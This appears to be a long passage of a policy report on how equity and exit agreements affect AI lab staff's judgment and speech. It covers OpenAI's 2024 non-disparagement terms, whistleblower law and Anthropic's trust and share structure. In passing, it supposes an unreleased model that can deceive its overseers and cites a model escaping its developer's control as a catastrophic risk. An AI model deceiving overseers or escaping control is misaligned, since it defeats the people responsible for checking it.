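A person who sells her equity keeps her gains but is no longer exposed to changes in the company's value. An engineer who sold shares for $2 million before tax in April keeps the proceeds even if she calls in December for a six-month delay. The shares she sold therefore give her no financial reason to find the delay unnecessary.

Her past gains may still affect how she thinks. She might feel grateful to the company, or want to believe she earned her fortune by doing something good. The advisers who kept recommending a bad investment after their bonus ended are a reason to take this seriously. Giving the proceeds away might reduce her gratitude, but it can't change the judgments she made while she owned the shares.

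What she buys with the money also matters. If she invests it in a rival developer or a chip maker, she still gains from fast AI progress, though less from her employer's success in particular. Even an ordinary index fund may hold a little of the stock she sold, because MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, was due to add Anthropic to them on November 30. That exposure is tiny if the fund is broad, and cash or government bonds would avoid it altogether.

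### When the law and the market limit sales

US law forbids employees to trade on important information about their company that the public doesn't have. An evaluator who discovers that an unreleased model can deceive its overseers may well have such information. She would then have to keep her shares until the company disclosed the finding or it no longer mattered to investors. The rule is fair to the people who would otherwise buy from her, but it stops her from divesting when her shares are most likely to influence what she reports.

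Under Rule 10b5-1, an employee who has no inside information may adopt a written plan that fixes the dates, amounts or prices of later share sales. The sales can then go ahead even if she learns inside information in the meantime. Ordinary employees have to wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and directors and officers at least 90. If an evaluator sells a twenty-fourth of her original shares each month, she will have none left after two years, but on average she will own about half of them during that time.

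Senior people also have to consider how investors will interpret their sales. A chief executive who sells $5 billion of shares to protect her judgment looks much like one who expects bad news. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that insider sales, or even the expectation of them, could hurt the share price and make it harder to raise money. A founder who sells to reduce her conflict of interest may therefore cause losses for colleagues who can't yet sell. Announcing a sales plan long in advance would make her sales less alarming, though investors could still wonder why she had adopted it.

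Anthropic's eight officers and directors have to report their trades to the US regulator, but its engineers and other employees do not. By November 26 none of the eight had reported selling on the open market, according to Novaknown, and one director, Chris Liddell, had bought 60,240 shares at the offer price, adding about $5 million to his exposure. The prospectus allowed other insiders, including employees, to sell 10% of their locked-up shares as soon as trading began, but nobody outside the company can tell which evaluators did so.

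Novaknown reports that the founders can sell 29% of their holdings about 180 days after the listing, in mid-May 2027, before the last of their shares leave the lock-up. Each could sell roughly 69 million shares, worth about $5.6 billion at the November 24 price and about 20 times what each sold in the offering. As officers, Dario and Daniela Amodei would have to adopt a trading plan by about mid-February to sell under one on the first possible day.

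## The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

A private company can control whether its staff sell their equity, even after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose equity they had already earned, or the chance to sell it, unless they promised never to criticise the company.

Piper's first article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), appeared on the news site Vox on May 17. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and his colleague Jan Leike had resigned that week, and outsiders were guessing at why. The two had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Piper attributed former employees' silence to an exit agreement she had seen. Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture on the day the article appeared, so the terms did not silence everyone.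 Piper's second article, which Vox published on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reproduced the most important ones.

### How the terms worked together

OpenAI paid its staff largely in profit participation units. Employees tended to assume that they would keep their vested units permanently, as is normal with vested equity. But the paperwork they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including the vested ones. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past grievances, so few employees gave the requirement much thought.

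The release that OpenAI presented to departing employees went much further. It included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and anyone who signed also agreed not to reveal that it existed. According to Piper, a former employee who signed and later criticised the company could still lose her vested units. She therefore had a reason to stay quiet for as long as she owned any.

OpenAI let a former employee keep her vested units in exchange for her silence. What each side gives in a contract is called its consideration, and courts are often unwilling to count something the other person already owns. She could therefore have argued that OpenAI gave her nothing in return. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always depended on signing a release. A former employee could find out which argument would win only by risking the units in court.

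She also had little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, although the equity rules allowed 60 days. When one employee asked for another week, OpenAI said it required a signature within seven days. It warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing could affect their equity. Most former employees gave in. California requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement. A week normally contains five, so the deadline itself may have been legal.

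One departing employee refused to sign the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, warning him in new documents that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units, so OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had taken nothing from him, but with no other way to sell them, he might have waited many years for cash.

The rules of the holding company that managed staff equity gave OpenAI the power to do this. They let it decide at its absolute discretion who could sell in a tender offer, and reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed. The second power could worry current staff as well as those leaving. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo about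 what he saw as weak security. Zvi warns that this is only Aschenbrenner's account, and OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested equity. But a colleague who had read the rules and was thinking of writing a similar memo would have known that she could lose her vested equity as well as her job.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his work included forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" by spending more effort on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving its models. Altman seemed to agree, Kokotajlo says, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit documents.

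On the forum LessWrong, the user simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work compensate Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo replied that his OpenAI equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this net worth included the equity.

He put their value at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, while TIME gave a figure of about $2 million. If the units were worth $1.7 million and made up 85% of the family's wealth, losing them would have reduced that wealth from $2 million to $300,000. On the logarithmic measure used earlier for donation pledges, that loss would have felt about 18 times as bad as a 10% fall in the share price would feel to an Anthropic founder who had pledged nothing.

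Kokotajlo did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI. He wrote on LessWrong that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future, and that he was a little afraid of media attention. By refusing to sign the exit agreement, he was giving up most of his family's wealth for the right to express an opinion. He still had no right to reveal trade secrets, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining continued to apply.

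He kept the units. Piper had first reported that he had to surrender them, as he himself believed at the time. After OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, he confirmed that he still had his. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2025, more accurately describes him as having risked millions of dollars. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when he left and $852 billion in March 2026, so if he still owns the stake, it is probably worth several times what he expected to lose.

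In June 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, apparently using the unreleased model GPT-4, without approval from a safety board that it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later told the newspaper that they had included an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. If Kokotajlo had promised never to criticise OpenAI, the public might not have heard his claim or Microsoft's correction.

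### What Altman said and what he had signed

OpenAI did not comment before the first article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

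On May 18 Altman posted an apology, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes at length. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling it. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

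The documents that Vox published four days later bore several executives' signatures.

| Document | Signed by | What it let OpenAI do |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to departing staff | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people | Require a release within 60 days before staff could keep vested units |
| Lifelong non-disparagement agreement | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Forbid criticism in return for units already vested |
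| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, April 10, 2023 | Sam Altman | Cancel vested units and choose who could sell in tender offers |

Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly. Gizmodo wrote that the leak suggested Altman did know. His signatures are weaker evidence than Gizmodo implied, because chief executives sign many long legal documents prepared by their lawyers, and some don't read them. The signatures do show that he approved the powers and could have learned about them by reading the documents. Kwon's claim that the team had only just noticed the provision is harder to believe. He had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and OpenAI staff were quoting the condition to people who asked for more time.

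None of the published documents contradicts Altman's statement that OpenAI never clawed back vested equity, and no former employee is publicly known to have lost units this way, so the statement may be true. It was still a poor answer to the complaint, as *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, argued. The post said that what mattered was whether OpenAI had threatened to take equity and whether former staff could sell the units they kept.

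### Why an unused threat can silence people

OpenAI's record of zero clawbacks is what one would expect either if it never meant to use the provision or if the threat worked perfectly, since a company has no critic to punish when everyone signs and stays quiet. Former staff had no way to tell which was true.

Even a small chance of losing most of one's wealth is a strong deterrent. Suppose that a former employee's family has $2 million, of which $1.7 million is in vested units, as Kokotajlo's family probably did. If she criticises the company, it cancels the units with probability *p*. With logarithmic utility, the risk feels as bad to her as a certain loss of *x* million dollars, where

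ln(2 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)ln 2 + *p* ln 0.3.

| Chance that the company cancels the units | Average loss | Certain loss that would feel as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17,000 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $85,000 | $181,000 |
| 20% | $340,000 | $631,000 |

A woman who is 95% sure that OpenAI is bluffing should therefore treat a critical interview as if it cost her family $181,000. She can expect little in return, because nearly all of any benefit from her warning would go to other people.

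The secrecy made the threat stronger. A former employee could have lowered her estimate of *p* if she had known that several colleagues had refused to sign and still had their units, but those who signed could not mention the agreement. The secrecy also kept current staff from learning what they would face on leaving. Had they known, they might have organised against the agreement or sold more of their units in the next tender offer.

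Some participants in the LessWrong discussion thought donors should fund a lawsuit instead of compensating Kokotajlo, because a ruling would protect everyone at once. They doubted that a court would let OpenAI take vested equity from people who refused to sign, and they may well have been right. But even a weak legal claim can frighten someone who would need years and a lot of money to defeat it, especially if most of their money is the disputed equity.

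It is hard to know how many people the terms silenced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, claims that OpenAI prevented hundreds of former employees from ever criticising it. Those hundreds must include many who had no criticism to make, and others who would have kept quiet anyway out of loyalty or concern for their careers. After OpenAI lifted the restriction for most people, a few former employees began to criticise it by name, but hundreds did not. The terms probably silenced only a minority, which may have included the people with the most serious concerns.

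### How OpenAI changed its terms

On May 23, CNBC reported that OpenAI had told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and released former employees from theirs, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

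Departing employees who negotiate individual terms are the most likely to have mutual agreements, and they tend to be senior. The exception may therefore still cover some of the people who know most about how OpenAI's leaders make decisions.

Outsiders also found it hard to check whether everyone else had received the memo, because a former employee might be silent by choice or because of a contract. The LessWrong post on canaries proposed a solution based on a practice at some technology companies, which used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data. A company that later received one could delete the sentence without breaking the law, and users would infer what had happened. Former OpenAI staff could likewise state publicly that they were free to criticise the company, which would make a colleague's failure to do so more suspicious.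 Few had confirmed this freedom when the post appeared.

The May promises did not cover tender offers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that the company did not expect this to change. In June 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former staff alike in share sales. In July, five US senators asked OpenAI to give up its power to exclude people from tender offers. The company replied instead that it would not cancel vested equity.

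Fortune's *I'm just stuck* (2026) profiled a former researcher with about $700,000 of OpenAI equity that he could not yet sell. He said he considered it overvalued, which was against his own financial interest, so neither the size of his stake nor the company's control over it had kept him quiet. Under the original exit terms, he could have lost all of the equity for giving the interview.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the SEC complaint

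On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo told The New York Times that several people still at OpenAI signed anonymously because they feared retaliation. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns outside the companies.

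The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with any "vested economic benefit", which covers excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their equity. They also wanted staff to have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. Their most contested request was that companies not retaliate against someone who publicly shares confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company can reasonably object that an employee might misjudge the danger and publish details that help a competitor or an attacker. The signatories accepted that trade secrets deserve protection, but wanted staff to have a last resort when the company was the problem.

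OpenAI answered that it already had ways for employees to express concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline helps when managers don't know about a problem, but it is of little use when they know and have decided to go ahead anyway.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They alleged that the company's agreements had required staff to waive the SEC's whistleblower rewards and to get OpenAI's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against the company over the complaint.

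SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without permission. The agency knew of no case in which KBR had stopped anyone from coming forward. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, for exit agreements that made staff waive whistleblower rewards. Because the SEC has punished companies for the wording of a contract alone, never having enforced the contract is a weak defence. The rule covers only reports to the SEC, not disclosures to journalists.

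### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024 a LessWrong user wrote that the company had asked at least some employees to sign secret ones. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied there in July that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity, had begun removing them in June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

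Severance is extra money, so a departing employee who turns down $100,000 of it to keep her freedom to speak loses nothing she has already earned. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected to lose $1.7 million. Anthropic's terms were therefore much less coercive, and many ordinary companies use similar ones to avoid public quarrels with people they have laid off.

But Anthropic's agreements had much the same effect on outsiders whenever the signer believed she had to keep them secret. Someone who heard her praise the company or say nothing about it could not know that it had paid her not to criticise it. One participant in the earlier LessWrong discussion argued that someone bound by such an agreement should not take a job where people might take their silence about the company as approval. The participant saw nothing wrong with ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect particular information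 but leave people free to give their opinions.

In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how it would manage the risks of its models. The promise was that any non-disparagement clause it offered would allow people to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. Employees could hold the company to this more easily if it were in their contracts, since a company can rewrite its policy without asking them.

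### The law in late 2026

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who advised the "Right to Warn" group for free, pointed out in the New York Times report that whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report illegal activity. But much of what worries staff at AI developers is legal. For example, a company that releases a model its own evaluators consider too dangerous may not be breaking any law.

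California addressed part of this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act bars frontier developers from adopting rules or contracts that prevent certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who report one. This protection applies even if no law has been broken. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

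An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. Cancelling her vested equity or shutting her out of a tender offer would probably count as retaliation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

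SB 53 would nonetheless have given Kokotajlo only limited help. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a researcher who forecasts AI progress might not qualify. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not newspaper interviews. A developer could probably still pay a departing evaluator never to criticise it in public, as long as the contract left her free to go to the authorities. Other California laws forbid exit agreements that stop people from discussing unlawful conduct at work, but they don't cover a lawful decision that a former employee considers reckless.

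Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. The bill would give federal protection to employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, to Congress or within the company, and an employer could not make them waive these rights in a contract. The bill would apply nationwide and cover far more staff than SB 53, but like SB 53 it is designed for reports to authorities and managers.

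The European Union's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, goes further by sometimes protecting people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. It also covers people who have already left their jobs. The disclosure must still concern a suspected breach of the law.

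Anthropic's listing has given its American staff one more protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. An evaluator who believes that Anthropic has hidden a serious danger from investors could rely on this protection. If the company had disclosed the danger and released the model anyway, the Act probably would not protect her, because the company would not have deceived its shareholders.

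### Leverage over people with sound judgment

OpenAI's exit terms could stop former employees from criticizing the company without changing what they believed, whereas in the experiments on commissions and wishful thinking, money changed what people believed or recommended. Kokotajlo had a bleak view of OpenAI while he owned $1.7 million of its units, and the terms would only have stopped him from expressing it.

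Such a threat most affects people whose judgment the equity has not distorted. A former evaluator who has persuaded herself that the company's models are safe has no criticism to withhold, so a non-disparagement agreement does not restrict her in practice. A colleague who saw the same test results and recognised the danger has to choose between keeping his savings and warning others.

Threats that silence former employees can badly mislead outsiders. Suppose 100 people have left a company and 30 of them think it is reckless. If everyone speaks freely, 30% of what the public hears is critical. If threats silence 25 of the 30, the public hears from 75 people, of whom five, or about 7%, are critical. The company now seems to have the confidence of nearly all its former employees, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind.

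A donation pledge doesn't solve this problem while the company can still cancel the equity. Suppose an employee has $2 million in vested units and has pledged 80% of them to a charity that distributes malaria nets. If the company threatens to cancel everything, she stands to lose $400,000 and the charity $1.6 million. She might have accepted losing her own money but find it much harder to take nets away from children, so the more sincerely she means her pledge, the less it weakens the threat.

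After an employee transfers her units to a donor-advised fund, her employer may still decide whether the fund can sell them. Selling the units herself protects her better, unless her contract lets the company demand the proceeds back. Once a listed company's lock-up ends, staff can sell vested shares without relying on its tender offers, but the company can usually still dismiss them before the rest vest.

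A company can also remove the threat itself by promising in each employee's contract never to cancel vested equity, or restrict its sale, because of what the employee says. A company that never meant to punish critics gives up little by promising this. The company could still take equity back for fraud, and American listed companies must still recover some executive pay after correcting errors in their accounts.

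## Giving decisions to people without a stake

An employee whose contract protects her vested equity can speak freely, but her shares still give her a financial interest when she judges a model. A company can address this conflict without changing anyone's equity by giving its most important decisions to people who own none. OpenAI tried this in 2019 and Anthropic in 2023, and American law has long required something similar of government officials and auditors.

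### OpenAI's rule on directors

In March 2019, OpenAI created a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of the board's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, such as payouts to investors and employees.

The second limit worked only if someone first recognised that a decision involved a conflict. The conflict is obvious with a payout, but a model's release date can look like an engineering question, even though it may matter more to investors than any payout. Directors with stakes had a reason to treat the date as an engineering question.

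Two of the six members of OpenAI's board in November 2023, Brockman and Sutskever, owned equity. Sutskever and the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. The independent directors had no equity, so they could threaten a valuation of more than $80 billion without losing money. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity campaigned for Altman's return, and he was back in five days, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Toner and McCauley left the board.

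OpenAI's announcement of its October 2025 restructuring did not mention a limit on directors' stakes. The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured a different safeguard, under which the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit can also halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board.

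Anyone with a list of the directors' holdings could have checked whether OpenAI was obeying the 2019 rule. A requirement to consider only the mission can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what a director considers when she votes. If her shares have gradually made her more confident that a model is safe, she can approve it with only the mission in mind and believe that she has complied.

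### The trust behind Anthropic's board

Anthropic, like OpenAI's business, is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted more than this because the law allows directors to balance the public's interests against shareholders' but does not make them answer to the public. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. Under the same law, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing them, unless it would at an ordinary company.

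Anthropic gave a trust run by outsiders the power to elect and remove a majority of its board. The trust holds a single Class T share, which carries this power but pays nothing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an explanation published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who had advised the company, presents the trust as Anthropic's main innovation.

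Four of the five trustee seats are filled, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, wrote in August 2026 that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and no shares. A trustee might want to keep that income, but it doesn't rise when Anthropic releases a model.

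According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026 that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board. For most of the trust's first three years, the other directors could have outvoted its appointees whenever the two groups disagreed.

The trustees' power over a particular model is indirect. Anthropic gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If they thought he was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the directors to stop him, or replace directors who refused and wait for the new ones to act. That might take weeks, which could be too slow to stop a release that can happen in a day.

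Trustees can still have influence before matters reach that point. A person familiar with the arrangement told Weinberg that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety. Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another company official, who both owned equity, decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate. They then had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before releasing the model, which gave the trustees time to object.

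### The founders' share and the employees' votes

The first draft of Anthropic's registration statement contained no special share for the founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added the Class F share, which pays nothing but gives the founders' jointly owned company 50.1% of general votes, including votes on directors that the trust does not choose.

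Bercea explains that each founder still at that company has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as ordinary shareholders' Class A votes. The share has no expiry date, but it disappears if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could control a majority of the general vote.

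The founders also vote their ordinary shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the total, according to Bercea. When they agree, they therefore control about 61% of the general vote.

The Class F share carries no economic rights, but the founders who vote it still have a financial stake because each owns about $20 billion in ordinary shares at the offer price. The Class F share protects them from outside investors, who might otherwise remove directors for delaying a profitable model, but it does not reduce their own interest in the share price. It does make that interest easier to give up, since Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of her shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Amodei can already vote 4.6 million shares, worth about $384 million at the offer price, that belong to donor-advised funds.

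Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock. Anthropic confirms on the cover of its registration statement that this stock has no economic rights and carries votes only on "certain limited matters". The cover does not mention pledges, so the evidence that votes follow pledged shares is still the account by thezvi, who read the whole filing. He also concluded that employees can use their Class E votes to help the founders overrule the trust, or can protect the trustees by refusing to side with the founders.

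Weighting votes by pledges favours people who have promised to give up some of their wealth, but who can still have a stake in the company. An early employee who has pledged half her equity still owns the other half, and she may care a great deal about how much the pledged half is worth to her charities. Someone who refused equity on principle would have nothing to pledge, and so presumably almost no vote.

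The votes are also likely to be concentrated. TechCrunch's estimates of pledges and matching shares implied that staff on the older, three-for-one match made about two-thirds of the pledges by value. They received their offer letters before mid-May 2024, and the company had about 940 employees at the end of that year. If votes are proportional to pledges, about two-thirds of the Class E votes may come from fewer than a fifth of today's 5,300 employees, whose shares have gained the most.

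| Who votes or decides | What they control | Their personal stake |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Election and removal of most directors | No shares |
| Directors | Oversight of the company, including the choice of chief executive | Some own shares |
| Founders, through Class F | 50.1% of general votes | About $20 billion each at the offer price |
| Employees, through Class E | Certain limited matters | Usually shares, some of them pledged |
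| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of general votes, which includes the founders' own shares | All own shares |

### Whether the directors own shares

The trustees have no shares, but the directors they choose may own some. The trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the board in 2025, and he is now its lead independent director. He holds 9,410 restricted stock units, according to Bercea, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $78,000, a small sum for a billionaire.

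Hastings may care more about a larger, charitable stake. Before the listing, a donor-advised fund he established expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares. If it bought the full amount, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the fund $30 million. Hastings would lose nothing personally, but the fund would have less money for the grants he recommends to causes he supports.

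Before the listing, Bercea reported a proposed $3 million share purchase by another director, Chris Liddell. He later bought 60,240 shares at the offer price for about $5 million, according to Novaknown. Liddell sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If that committee recommended delaying a model and the shares fell 10% below the offer price, Liddell would lose about $500,000 on the shares he bought.

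None of this breaks the usual rules of corporate governance. Nasdaq considers directors independent if they have no relationship with the company that would interfere with their judgment, and it does not count owning shares as such a relationship. Many investors want directors to own shares so that they care about the share price. That makes sense if the danger is lazy or self-serving managers, but Anthropic's trust is supposed to protect the public from harmful decisions that would raise the share price.

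Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the rule requiring an independent nominating committee. As KSL reports, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its largest individual shareholders, on the committee, where she helps pick candidates for the board.

Anthropic could extend the trustees' rule to the directors they appoint by paying those directors in cash and forbidding them to buy shares. It could start with the safety and risk committee, whose members have the least need to care about the share price.

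### The dispute over how much power the trust has

Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to a provision that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company's lawyers had described this as a failsafe that protected stockholders from the trustees. Outsiders did not know how large the supermajority had to be or who held the votes, so they could not tell how hard the provision would be to use.

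Time reported that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Israel may have meant only that Anthropic's trustees would not act so abruptly. Still, a board of people without a stake would add very little protection if it could never do anything investors fear.

The listing clarified who could override the trustees, but the worry remains. Suppose the trustees replace several directors to stop a release that the founders think is safe. The founders would have billions of dollars at stake, and the employees with the most votes would have large holdings and pledges. All of them might sincerely believe that the trustees had panicked, and their equity would make that belief easier to hold. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's founders and staff could reverse the trustees'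 decision by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse a decision by directors without equity.

thezvi also argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI research. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, was one of the first five, but he left in 2024 to join a US government institute that tests AI models.

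Anthropic has reasons for giving its founders so much power. In its filing, it called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reported. It also warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. If the founders deserve that confidence, ordinary shareholders would be worse guardians of that mission, since most are connected to Anthropic only by the money they invested.

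A failsafe is reasonable for an experiment this unusual, because a trust that nobody could overrule would have its own dangers. A few people who choose their own successors would control the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, and nobody could remove them if they proved foolish or fell under someone's influence. They would also lose no money if they wrecked the company.

The people who hold the failsafe have the same interest that the trust is meant to counter. Anthropic could reduce this problem by requiring a public announcement and a delay of several months before any vote to overrule the trustees took effect. Founders with a good reason to overrule them would lose little by waiting, and regulators, customers and the press would have time to question their reasons.

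The trust will gain power if the founders leave. According to thezvi, the Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, and the trust will then largely run the company. KSL reports that the board will also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for investors to replace the directors quickly. The trust is therefore likely to be strongest many years from now, when the most important decisions about AI may already have been made.

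### What the law demands of officials and auditors

Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that she knows could affect her financial interests. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the money influenced her, so the law, like Thompson, addresses the situation rather than the motive.

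The law also counts the interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee. If a similar rule applied to Anthropic's trustees, Shah could not vote on a matter that would affect his charity's finances. Such a conflict might arise if Anthropic's staff or its Public Benefit Fund gave money to the charity.

An official with a conflict can stay out of the matter or sell the asset. Diversified funds are exempt, as are small holdings, such as $15,000 or less in a listed company that is a party to the matter. If these rules covered an evaluator at Anthropic with $1 million in its shares, she could not write the safety report on a new model until she had sold them.

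An official who has to sell shares can face a large tax bill, so Section 1043 of the tax code lets her defer it. If she obtains a certificate of divestiture and reinvests the proceeds within 60 days in government bonds or approved diversified funds, she owes no tax on the gain until she sells those investments. Henry Paulson sold about $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares on these terms when he became Treasury secretary in 2006.

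Suppose someone sells $4 million of shares that cost her almost nothing. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, she would owe about $950,000. An official with a certificate of divestiture could defer that tax and reinvest the whole $4 million, while an AI company employee who sold for the same reason would have just over $3 million left, before any state tax. Congress could offer the same deferral to staff who evaluate dangerous models. The government would still collect most of the tax eventually, and those staff would have one less good reason to keep their shares.

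The criminal rule has a large exception. The official who appointed someone can grant that person a waiver after deciding that the financial interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received two waivers in 2025, one for each subject. Before the first, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in digital assets. The New York Times found that in November 2025 he still had at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was using his position to enrich himself.

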